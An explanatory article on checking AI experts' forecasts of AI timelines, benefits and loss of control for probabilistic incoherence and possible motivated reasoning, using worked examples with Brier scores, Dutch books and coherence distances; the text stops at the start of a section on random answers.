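# Testing expert AI risk forecasts for internal incoherence and motivated reasoning

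## What AI experts are asked, and why consistency is checked

AI risk forecasts are probabilities that people assign to the arrival and consequences of advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers collect them from AI experts through surveys, panels and tournaments, and policymakers use them as one input when they plan. Most of the events are decades away, so nobody can yet judge how good the forecasts are, but anyone can check whether a single expert's answers are consistent with each other. If they are not, the expert may have shifted one of them toward what he or she would like to be true.

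A hypothetical machine-learning researcher gives a 50% chance that human-level AI will exist by 2045 and, if it does, a 90% chance that it goes well for humanity. The researcher also gives an 8% chance that people will have permanently lost control of advanced AI by 2045. These answers look consistent, since 8% is less than the 10% chance left for things going badly if human-level AI exists by then.

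Out of 100 possible futures, the researcher's answers imply that human-level AI exists by 2045 in 50 and goes well in 45 of those. That leaves five in which people could have lost control, but the researcher's answers require eight. The answers would be consistent if the researcher raised the chance of arrival by 2045 to 80%, lowered the chance of a good outcome to 84%, or cut the chance of lost control to 5%. The arithmetic doesn't show which answer to change. The contradiction also depends on two assumptions about what the terms mean, namely that only human-level AI could escape control and that a world where people have lost control has not gone well. A researcher who rejects either assumption may not have contradicted themselves.

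Answers of this kind are linked forecasts, that is, forecasts by one person whose values constrain each other.

### The three judgments and the people who give them

The researcher's answers concern timelines (when advanced AI arrives), benefit (how good its effects are) and controllability (how likely people are to keep advanced AI under effective control). Real survey questions are longer and define their terms. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to consider whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. Some were instead asked when full automation of labor (FAOL) would arrive, the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply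 than human workers. On benefit, respondents assumed that HLMI will exist at some point and divided 100% probability among long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

The control question is the awkward one because it combines a loss of control with a resulting catastrophe. Some respondents gave the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. An expert who expects people to lose control of many systems, but with tolerable results, should give a low number. "Advanced AI systems" also need not mean HLMI, a loophole the invented researcher could use.

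Three projects have gathered such answers on a large scale. One is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023 among researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In October 2023, 2,778 of them took part, giving probabilities, years and answers on multiple-choice scales. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues explain in the 2025 journal version of their paper that random subsets of respondents saw different wordings of the same question.

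The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Williams, writing with the institute, counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had been among the most accurate participants in forecasting tournaments. Participants explained their forecasts in writing and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes bonuses for persuasive reasons and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

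Since mid-2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, industry and policy specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. Panelists forecast probabilities, dates and quantities, sometimes assuming slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030, and explain their reasoning.

None of these projects began as a test of motives, so a check on linked forecasts is limited to the data they collected. The check needs answers from the same person about the same event at about the same time. Each ESPAI respondent saw only some of the questions. LEAP panelists see more over the months, but they answered questions on catastrophes in May and June 2026 and on health and wealth in June and July, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. A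 panelist whose answers conflict across those two rounds may have changed their mind between them.

Definitions of "human-level AI" also vary. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a commercial system that beats strong professionals at nearly all the non-physical work of desk occupations, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. HLMI also covers physical tasks and has to be cheaper than human workers. LEAP panelists forecast whether most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year they will agree. A panelist who expects AGI soon but thinks the others will be slow to agree that it exists can therefore consistently give a late date. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND,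 Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that differing definitions account for much, but not all, of the apparent disagreement about AGI.

### Why nobody can score the answers yet

The obvious way to judge forecasters is by accuracy, or how close their forecasts come to what happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the gold standard as asking forecasters unresolved questions, waiting for the outcomes, and then computing a score.

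A common choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to rain on Monday and 30% to rain on Tuesday, and it rains only on Monday. The squared differences are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, so the Brier score is 0.065. Lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 whatever the weather. (Some researchers use a version twice as large, which runs from 0 to 2.)

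Forecasts of AI risk can take a long time to check against outcomes. The call for XPT participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, set out horizons of under three years, ten years, and thirty years or more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, outcomes are known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and the next batch comes due in 2030. Those 38 cover topics such as AI benchmarks, hydrogen prices and carbon capture, but not whether civilization survives the century.

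Extinction forecasts have a worse problem than slow resolution, because they can be scored only if humanity survives. If one forecaster puts the risk at 10% and another at 1%, survival gives them Brier scores of 0.01 and 0.0001, where lower is better. The lower forecast therefore scores better whenever scoring is possible, even if the risk really was 10% and people were lucky.

Forecasters can be scored before the long-run outcome is known. One way is to score them on short-run events that might be early signs of that outcome, but Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that the relevance of such events can be disputed. Another is reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose for questions that won't be answered for decades. They split skilled forecasters into separate groups and reward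 each person for predicting the other group's median forecast, which provides feedback within days. The method relies on both groups honestly trying to find the truth, and it would do little to expose motivated reasoning if both groups wished for the same answer.

A set of probabilities is coherent if it follows the rules of probability, and checking this takes only the person's own answers, so it can be done before the outcome is known. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock give the example of people who assign a lower probability to a war in the next three years than to war in the separate years. They call such checks "especially valuable" where accuracy is hard to measure and even careful judges can be erratic, referring specifically to the extreme events to which people give probabilities near zero.

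Coherent forecasts can still be inaccurate. A person who gives a 95% chance of rain tomorrow and a 5% chance of a dry day is coherent even in the Sahara, where rain is rare. Incoherence also comes in degrees, and researchers can measure how far a set of answers lies from the nearest set that obeys the rules of probability.

Many linked forecasts are conditional, meaning that the forecaster assumes some other event happens. The invented researcher's 90% was conditional on human-level AI by 2045. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe under slow and under rapid progress. A conditional forecast describes what the forecaster expects if the condition holds, not what the condition would cause, so the difference between those two estimates may not be the effect of speed on danger. Karger, Monrad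 and colleagues give an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster can coherently believe that a mask mandate saves lives and still predict more deaths if the government imposes one, because governments are most likely to impose mandates when the epidemic is severe. Similarly, an expert might expect rapid AI progress mostly in scenarios where governments have regulated little, and part of the extra danger would then come from the weak regulation.

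### Reasoning toward a conclusion

Motivated reasoning is reaching a belief partly because one wants it to be true or useful, not only because of the evidence. In the classic account, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Kunda (1990) counts any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning as a motive. This includes the wish to be right, which Kunda calls an accuracy goal, and the wish to arrive at a particular conclusion, which Kunda calls a directional goal. In the experiments Kunda reviews, people who expected to have to justify their judgments, and so had reason to be accurate, relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. They also stuck less closely to an initial figure when they estimated probabilities.

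People with a directional goal, meaning they want to reach a particular conclusion, search their memory for facts and rules that support it, and sometimes combine these into new theories. Kunda's example is a student who hopes to do well at university, recalls past successes more readily than failures, and works out why their personality suits academic life. The student does not notice that other memories could have supported the opposite case. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this state. But people also try to construct a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and when they cannot, they give up the conclusion they wanted.

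Kunda admitted that the evidence for the biased search was mostly indirect and the case "by no means ironclad". Psychologists had argued for years over whether prior beliefs, without any wish, could produce the same results. Still, the account suggests why AI forecasts might be vulnerable to motivated reasoning. The evidence about 2045 is thin and mixed, so a knowledgeable person can defend a wide range of numbers to a dispassionate observer, and the limit that Kunda describes should constrain forecasters only weakly. Trying to be objective may not help much. In one experiment that Kunda cites, people told to be objective still judged unwelcome research more harshly than welcome research, but people asked how they would have judged the same study with the opposite results did not.

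Motivated reasoning differs from lying, though the two are easy to confuse, because the people in Kunda's account believe what they say. Some experts may also lie. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock predict that those who see catastrophe as imminent will be the most willing to overstate risks on purpose and to insist that the overstatement is sincere. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist* as suspecting that people may make some of the grandest claims about AI "with at least one eye on marketing". If such a claim was never anyone's considered estimate, comparing it with the speaker's other answers would reveal little about how the speaker reasons.

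A financial interest gives a forecaster a possible motive for bias but doesn't show that the motive affected the forecast. An engineer with shares in an AI company may weigh the evidence scrupulously. People without shares may have other motives, such as a professor who badly wants a rival's theory to fail. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict, a sensible precaution that doesn't require judging whether any individual is biased.

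A wrong forecast also does not show that the forecaster's reasoning was motivated. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents know AI but have no known unusual skill at forecasting, so many honest errors are to be expected. Motivated forecasts are also sometimes right, as when a hopeful guess comes true.

Motives can push each of the three judgments in either direction. An early date for human-level AI attracts investors to a company, and it also adds urgency to a campaign for regulation. A late date suits someone who doesn't want new rules, or who has spent twenty years on a skill that machines might soon acquire. High estimates of benefit suit people who want their life's work to be good for the world, while a critic of the industry may want low ones. Motives are hardest to infer for controllability. A developer has reason to hope that control is easy. A safety researcher becomes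 more important if control is difficult, but presumably also wants the research to succeed and to live in a world where it has. Knowing a person's job therefore doesn't settle which way their wishes would push the estimate.

It remains to be tested whether incoherence reveals motive and whether it predicts error. The researcher who answered 8% when the other two answers, 50% and 10%, left room for only 5% may have wanted AI to go well, may have wanted to sound an alarm, or may not have multiplied the two numbers. Someone whose wishes had shifted all three answers consistently might show no incoherence at all. Incoherence could predict error even if motives play no part, since a person who handles probabilities carelessly may also be careless with evidence, but only forecasts with known outcomes can establish whether it does.

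## The rules that link timeline, benefit and control forecasts

Two forecasts can contradict each other only if a rule of probability links them. AI forecasts involve only a few such rules, and applying them takes only basic arithmetic. In the table, P(A) is the probability of an event A, and P(B | A) is the probability of B if A happens. In each row, the last column gives answers that break the rule.

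| Rule | Formula | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 60% that AGI arrives by 2040, 60% that it does not |
| Subsets | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A can happen only when B does | 5% that AI causes human extinction by 2100, 3% that anything does |
| Exclusive alternatives | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B cannot both happen | 50% that AGI first arrives in the 2030s, 30% that it first arrives in the 2040s, 60% for the two decades together |
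| Later dates | P(by 2040) ≤ P(by 2050) | 55% for AGI by 2040, 50% for AGI by 2050 |
| Conditionals | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B \| A) | 50% for AGI by 2040, 80% that it cures most cancers if it arrives, 20% for both |
| Total probability | P(B) = P(A) × P(B \| A) + P(not A) × P(B \| not A) | 60% for AGI by 2040, 20% for loss of control if it arrives, 2% if not, 3% overall |

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests forecasts by AI systems against ten rules of this kind, which also apply to forecasts by people.

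The rule for later dates is a case of the subset rule, because every future in which someone has built AGI by 2040 is also one in which someone has built it by 2050. It applies only to cumulative questions, so an expert can coherently think AGI is more likely to arrive during the 2030s than during the 2040s. It also doesn't apply to whether AGI will exist in 2050, since a war or a ban could remove systems that had been built by then.

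The probabilities of events that can happen together also constrain each other, though more loosely. Suppose someone gives 70% to AGI by 2040 and 60% to a doubling of average world income by then. Out of 100 futures, 30 lack AGI and 40 lack the doubling, so at most 70 lack at least one of them. At least 30 must therefore contain both, and at most 60 can, because only 60 contain the doubling. A forecast of 20% for both happening would be incoherent, whatever the forecaster believes about how AGI affects income.

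Some question formats prevent respondents from breaking a coherence rule. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents to divide 100% among long-run outcomes, the answers had to total 100%, so checking the sum would not test respondents' coherence.

### A forecast that is 9.8 points too low

The last row of the table combines timelines with control. An expert gives a 60% chance that AGI arrives by 2040. If it does, the expert gives a 20% chance that people lose control of advanced AI by 2050, and if it does not, a 2% chance. These answers imply an overall risk of

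0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.12 + 0.008 = 0.128, or 12.8%.

The same expert answers 3% when asked directly for the chance of losing control by 2050. The signed gap is the direct estimate minus the implied one, or 3 − 12.8 = −9.8 percentage points. A negative gap means the expert's direct estimate is lower than the risk implied by their other answers.

The expert could remove the contradiction by raising the direct answer to 12.8%. Keeping it at 3% would require cutting either the chance of AGI by 2040 from 60% to about 5.6% or the risk if AGI arrives from 20% to about 3.7%. Lowering only the 2% figure wouldn't be enough, because the futures with AGI already contribute 12 percentage points.

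The contradiction is visible only if the survey includes the timeline question. Without it, the answers would look consistent, because 3% lies between 2% and 20% and some probability of AGI would produce it. The question about a future without AGI isn't needed to expose the contradiction, because the other answers already imply an overall risk of at least 12%.

### Strict links and expected ones

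All the constraints so far are strict, because they follow from the rules of probability and the definitions of the events. Other links between forecasts are only expected, because they depend on a view of how the world works, which a person can reject without contradicting themselves.

An expert can coherently forecast both a short timeline and a low risk, although many people expect short timelines to go with high risk because they leave less time to learn how to control the systems. Suppose an expert gives 90% to AGI by 2030, 1% to loss of control if it arrives by then, and zero if it does not. The overall risk is then 0.9%. The expert may be far too confident that control is easy, but that is an error about engineering and politics, which cannot be found by checking the arithmetic.

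High benefit is also compatible with high risk. An expert might give 65% to an extremely good long-run outcome, 30% to an extremely bad one and 5% to everything in between. Answers of 65% and 40% would be incoherent because the two outcomes exclude each other, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. But if the questions were about cures for diseases by 2035 and loss of control by 2050, both could happen in the same future, and 65% and 40% would be coherent.

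Definitions sometimes make a link between forecasts look strict when it is only expected. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has to do more tasks than the AGI of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, and do them more cheaply, but an expert can still coherently expect HLMI first. Only the panel's AGI has to be a commercial system, so HLMI could come first if a laboratory built such machines and kept them off the market.

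### Distance to the nearest coherent set

A yes-or-no check treats a total of 101% like a total of 160%. To tell such cases apart, Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, consider every coherent set of probabilities for the same events, find the one closest to the stated answers, and take the remaining difference as the amount of incoherence. There are several ways to define "closest". Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, use ordinary straight-line distance:

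distance = √[(p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² + … + (pₙ − yₙ)²]

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities a person stated, and y₁ to yₙ are those of the nearest coherent set. The result is the person's incoherence score, where zero means full coherence. Collins and colleagues use this score to give coherent people more weight when they combine judgments.

The expert in the table who gave 0.5 to AGI first arriving in the 2030s, 0.3 to the 2040s and 0.6 to the two decades together is a convenient example:

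1. The separate answers add up to 0.8, which is 0.2 more than the 0.6 for both decades.
2. The smallest correction, measured by squared changes, splits this excess equally among the three answers, so each moves by 0.2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.067.
3. The separate answers go down and the combined one goes up, giving 0.433, 0.233 and 0.667. These are coherent, since 0.433 + 0.233 equals 0.667 apart from rounding.
4. The distance is √(3 × 0.067²) ≈ 0.115.

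In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues describe a judge called Chris who gives a probability of 0.95 to one event, zero to another and 0.6 to both happening. The nearest coherent answers are 0.95, 0.3 and 0.3, at a distance of about 0.42, so Chris's error is far bigger than the AI expert's.

Conditional forecasts complicate the calculation because the rule multiplies answers together. For the expert who gave 60%, 20%, 2% and 3%, the nearest coherent answers are about 58.9%, 16.2%, zero and 9.5%, at a distance of 0.079. The correction changes every answer and sets the risk without AGI by 2040 to zero, though nothing suggests that the expert believes this. The nearest coherent set is therefore a reference point for measuring incoherence, not an estimate of what the expert thinks. Collins and colleagues note that when the constraints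 involve only addition and subtraction, the nearest set is provably unique and at least as accurate as the original, but this guarantee does not cover conditional forecasts.

Analysts should score each expert's incoherence before combining the answers. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues point out that if every expert is coherent, the averages of their probabilities for the same events are coherent too. Medians may not be. Suppose three experts are each certain that AGI will first arrive in a different decade. For each decade, two experts answer zero and one answers 100%, so all three medians are zero. Together, the medians imply that AGI won't arrive in any of those decades, which none of the experts believes. Many surveys report medians, and an incoherent set of medians doesn't show that any respondent was incoherent.

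### The sure profit of a trader

Another measure of incoherence, taken from an old argument in philosophy, is the profit a trader could make from the forecaster without risk. Suppose a forecaster who gives an event a 60% chance considers 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A forecaster who gives 60% to AGI by 2040 and 60% to no AGI by 2040 would then pay $1.20 for the two tickets. Exactly one will pay out, so the forecaster loses 20 cents whatever happens.

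A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the argument to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and states the theorem behind it: if a person's betting prices break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. Lehman and Kemeny each proved a converse theorem in 1955, showing that no such set exists if the prices obey the rules, given suitable restrictions on the bets.

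A trader can exploit the forecasts of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 with three bets, using tickets that pay $1 if AGI first arrives in the period they cover. The trader sells the expert a ticket for the 2030s at 50 cents and one for the 2040s at 30 cents, then buys from the expert a ticket covering either decade for 60 cents. The expert is now down 20 cents. If AGI first arrives in either decade, the expert collects $1 on one ticket and owes the trader $1 on the combined ticket. If it arrives in neither, no ticket pays. The expert loses 20 cents in every case, although each bet looked fair by the expert's own probabilities.

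Philosophers have used the theorem to argue that people ought to have coherent beliefs, but that inference is disputed. An incoherent person can refuse to bet, and a confused or generous trader could offer them bets that guarantee a gain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the problem with incoherence therefore can't be that it always leads to losses. Bets on human extinction pose a further problem because nobody would be left to collect. For AI forecasts, the trader's profit is useful mainly as a measure of incoherence.

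Profit can measure incoherence only if the betting is limited, because a trader who could buy unlimited tickets at fixed prices could make any amount of money from probabilities that total 101%. Paleka and colleagues limit the betting by treating the forecaster's probabilities as the opening prices of an automated market, where trading moves the price. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to r receives ln(r/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) dollars if it doesn't, where ln is the natural logarithm and a negative amount is a loss. The measure of incoherence is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee.

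Against the forecasts of 60% for AGI by 2040 and 60% for no AGI by 2040, the trader does best by moving both prices to 50%:

- If AGI arrives, the trader loses 0.182 on the ticket for AGI, because ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.182, and gains 0.223 on the ticket against it, because ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223.
- If AGI does not arrive, the gain and the loss change places.

The trader makes about 4.1 cents either way. Paleka and colleagues give a formula that yields the same result for any event x and its negation, where F is the forecaster's stated probability:

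profit = −2 ln(√[F(x)(1 − F(not x))] + √[(1 − F(x))F(not x)])

This measure differs from straight-line distance mainly near zero and one. Suppose a forecaster gives an event and its negation probabilities of 50% and 60%, or of 89% and 1%. Either pair adds up to ten points more or less than 100%, and both are 0.071 from the nearest coherent set. The trader's guaranteed profit is about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. Many estimates of AI catastrophe are small, and the difference between 0.1% and 1% hardly affects the distance even though one risk is ten times the other. The trader's profit is probably the better measure for these forecasts, but it is more sensitive to a careless answer of zero.

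Paleka and colleagues count a pair of forecasts as inconsistent only when the profit reaches 0.01, roughly what the trader could make from probabilities that total 110%. They allow some tolerance because an election model that gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next can still be useful. People who answer similar questions a month apart presumably deserve similar tolerance, though the threshold is a matter of judgment.

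### Why some coherent set always scores better

The Dutch book argument depends on betting, but the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved a related result about accuracy that doesn't. If forecasts are scored by squared error, as in the Brier score, then for any incoherent set of forecasts there is a coherent set for the same events that scores better whatever happens.

For example, suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AGI arrives by 2040 and a 60% chance that it doesn't. Whether or not it arrives, one forecast will be off by 0.4 and the other by 0.6, so the Brier score will be (0.16 + 0.36) ÷ 2 = 0.26. Answering 50% to both questions would give a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.25 in either case, and the forecaster wouldn't need to know anything more about AI to do so.

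The result also holds for the expert who gave 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6. The table gives the sum of the squared errors on the three questions.

| What happens | Original forecasts (0.5, 0.3, 0.6) | Nearest coherent set (0.433, 0.233, 0.667) |
|---|---|---|
| AGI first arrives in the 2030s | 0.500 | 0.487 |
| AGI first arrives in the 2040s | 0.900 | 0.887 |
| AGI arrives in neither decade | 0.700 | 0.687 |

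The coherent set scores 0.013 better in every row, which is the square of the distance (0.115). Hess and Levine state more generally that the improvement is always at least as large as the incoherence, provided the measure of incoherence matches the scoring rule.

The reason this works is geometric. The three forecasts are the coordinates of a point in space. Each possible outcome is also a point, with 1 for each event that happens and 0 for each that does not: (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0). The coherent forecasts form the triangle with these points as its corners. The expert's point lies off the triangle, and moving it to the nearest point on the triangle brings it closer to all three corners. The sum of squared errors is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner for the actual outcome, so the move improves the score whichever outcome occurs.

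*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007; published in a journal in 2009) extended the result to every continuous proper scoring rule, with scores added up across separate questions. A scoring rule is proper if people get their best expected score by stating exactly what they believe. For example, someone who thinks an event has a 60% chance expects a squared error of 0.24 when answering 60% and 0.2425 when answering 65%, so exaggerating makes the expected score worse. If the penalty were the plain error instead of its square, exaggerating would lower the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) establishes similar results under much weaker conditions.

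An incoherent forecaster can still be more accurate than a coherent one. Suppose Ana gives 90% to AGI by 2040 and 20% to no AGI by then, while Ben gives 20% and 80%. Only Ben is coherent, because Ana's probabilities add up to 110%. If AGI arrives by 2040, Ana's Brier score is 0.025 and Ben's is 0.64, where lower is better. If it doesn't, Ana scores 0.725 and Ben 0.04. The theorem guarantees that Ana would have scored slightly better with 85% and 15% in either case, but it doesn't show that Ben's forecasts are better than hers.

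Predd, Osherson and colleagues also prove that no forecast can beat a coherent one in every possible outcome. Two coherent experts who disagree about AI can therefore settle their dispute only with evidence about the world.

### Coherence over time

An expert's forecasts should also be coherent over time. Experts should change their forecasts as evidence arrives, but a coherent forecaster can't expect those changes to go, on average, in a particular direction. Today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Otherwise the forecaster already has a reason to change today's probability.

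Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, applies this rule to people who become worried about AI only when they see a new system. Writing soon after GPT-4's release, Carlsmith asked readers to imagine meeting its successors. If they could already predict that more capable systems would frighten them, they should be more worried now. Carlsmith admits to making this mistake, writing that "my gut did a bunch of updating" on trying the new models, even though Carlsmith's explicit beliefs had allowed for rapid progress.

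The rule limits the probability that experts can give to a large increase in their own estimate. Suppose an expert gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance and thinks there is a probability q of someday giving it 10%. Those futures alone contribute q × 10% to the average of the expert's possible future estimates. That average must be 1%, so q can't be more than 10%. Similarly, nobody should be more than 50% sure that their estimate will someday double. Carlsmith therefore asks people who dismiss the risk whether they are really that confident they will never become worried.

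An expert can still think their risk estimate is more likely to rise than to fall. In the earlier example, the answers about AGI implied a 12.8% risk of losing control by 2050. An expert who adopts that figure should raise it to about 20% if AGI arrives by 2040 and lower it to about 2% if it does not. The expert gives the increase a 60% chance, but the possible decrease is larger, so the average is still 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 2% = 12.8%. Carlsmith makes the same point about small risks that depend on a likely event. Someone may reasonably expect to worry more as AGI approaches and only later find out that the danger has passed.

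A coherent forecaster may make a single large change if the evidence is surprising. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, devised a test for a whole series of forecasts. They measure movement by adding the squares of all the changes, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability. Uncertainty is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a coherent forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

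In their example, a person about to watch two tosses of a fair coin gives two heads a 25% chance. If the first toss is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to either zero or 100%, so the movement is 0.25² + 0.5² = 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to zero and stays there, so the movement is 0.25² = 1/16. The average is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75. A forecaster who kept moving more than this would be changing their mind too much for how much they were learning.

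In data on nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014, with more than 3,000 forecasters, Augenblick and Rabin found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty could justify. People who moved a lot on one event tended to do so on others. The monthly surveys of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could support similar tests if they repeat the same probability questions often enough, but one expert's answers would rarely be conclusive. A forecaster who starts at 50% would need total movement above 2.69, equivalent to more than ten swings from 25% to 75% or back, before Augenblick and Rabin's bound could rule out coherent updating with 95% confidence. The test also can't show that a single forecaster moved too little, so it would miss an expert who resists changing a forecast.

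An expected date for AGI is much harder to test for coherence than a probability of AGI by a fixed year. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if people report only the expected value of some quantity, without saying how uncertain they are, any series of changes could come from coherent updating. An expert who moves the expected year of AGI from 2060 to 2035 and back again may be updating coherently if the dates they consider possible span centuries.

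Augenblick and Rabin's main test detects forecasts that keep drifting back toward 50%. They suggest that a version aimed at another value would probably be better at detecting "motivated beliefs", but the researcher would have to know in advance which value the person wanted to believe, and this is usually the difficult part with AI experts.

### Experts who have no precise probability

All these tests assume that an expert's number is a probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that probability is often the wrong tool for assessing the risk of AI catastrophe because most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than randomness.

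Lohn imagines someone who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to degree 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone who has to name a probability might say 1/3, the proportion of visible sides with a star. These are reasonable answers to different questions, and Lohn thinks experts may be mixing them up when they talk about AI.

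Lohn proposes describing an expert's view with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there won't be (N), and ignorance (I). The probability of catastrophe is C ÷ (C + N). A 25% chance of extinction could therefore mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], with no ignorance, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], with almost total ignorance. Lohn shows that two groups with probabilities of 0.1% and 25% could have the same C, 0.0005, and disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they don't know.

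The objection could mean that the expert in the earlier example answered two different questions and didn't contradict themselves. They may have taken the direct question to be about the strength of the evidence for losing control, and answered 3% on that basis. The numbers [0.03, 0.204, 0.766] include that 3% and still give a probability of 0.03 ÷ 0.234, or about 12.8%. Belief also doesn't follow the rule for complements. On the die, the Belief in a star is 1/6 and the Belief in no star is 2/6, which add up to 1/2 rather than 1.

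This is a good reason to ask experts what they meant, but checks on probabilities are still useful. Lohn acknowledges that the methods for combining Belief across experts can produce "strange and varied outcomes", and that people may be less accurate with Belief and Plausibility because they have had less practice. The brief recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities and also ask how strong the evidence is on each side. When a question clearly asks for a probability, the usual rules apply to the expert's answer.

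An expert may also be unable to choose between 10% and 20%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of a temperature rise of more than four degrees by 2080. Someone who gives this a probability of 0.75 might struggle to say why it shouldn't be 0.7497. One solution is to represent the person's belief by a set of probabilities, like a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. Climate researchers studying tipping points have asked experts for ranges in this way. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues suggest the simpler option of letting experts express ignorance by skipping a question.

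Probability ranges have their own coherence rules. De Finetti assumed that a person who won't buy a bet at some price must be willing to sell it at that price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* explains that later theorists dropped this assumption and allowed the highest buying price to be lower than the lowest selling price. These two prices are the ends of the range, and a version of the Dutch book theorem still applies.

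Suppose an expert gives 40–60% to AGI first arriving in the 2030s and 20–40% to the 2040s. The bottom of the combined range for the two decades must be at least 40% + 20% = 60%. The top must be at least 80%, since the expert allows 60% for the 2030s and never less than 20% for the 2040s. A combined range of 50–70% is therefore incoherent, even though some single numbers from the three ranges fit together, such as 40%, 20% and 60%. The mistake would be worse if no such numbers existed.

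Ranges also make the check on the loss-of-control forecast easier to pass. If the expert had given 40–80% for AGI by 2040, 10–30% for loss of control if it arrives by then and 0–5% if it doesn't, the implied risk would be anywhere from 4% to 25%. A direct answer of 3% would still conflict with the other answers, but a range of 2–5% could be reconciled with them because it overlaps with the implied range. With wide enough ranges, almost any set of answers would pass, so people running a survey that allows ranges need to check how wide they are as well as whether they are consistent.

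## What separates a motive from noise, misreading and feeling

The expert who put the chance of losing control of advanced AI at 3%, while their other answers implied 12.8%, has a signed gap of −9.8 percentage points. Suppose this expert also owns shares in an AI company. An observer might conclude that the expert lowered the direct estimate out of a wish for AI to be safe. Spelled out, the argument runs:

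1. The expert's answers clash.
2. The clash favors what the expert wants.
3. Nothing else explains it.
4. Therefore a motive influenced the answers.

Arithmetic can show that an expert's answers conflict, provided the expert understood the questions as the analyst does, but it can't show that the conflict favors the expert. A gap of −9.8 percentage points could come from a shift in different answers. A wish for safety could have lowered the risk estimate to 3%, but a wish for AGI to arrive soon could have produced the same gap by raising the chance of AGI by 2040 from 5.6% to 60%. An analyst who has seen the answers can find a wish to fit almost any gap, so the analyst has to write down the predicted direction before seeing them.

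Most of the difficulty is in ruling out other explanations. Suppose a fifth of experts are motivated, and 60% of those show a gap in the direction they want. If 40% of unmotivated experts show such a gap by accident, then out of 100 experts, 12 motivated and 32 unmotivated ones have it. Finding the gap in one expert then raises the chance that they are motivated only from 20% to 27%. If just 5% of unmotivated experts showed the gap by accident, the same finding would raise the chance to 75%. How strongly a gap suggests a motive therefore depends on how often people with no stake in the answer contradict themselves in the same way.

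### Random answers

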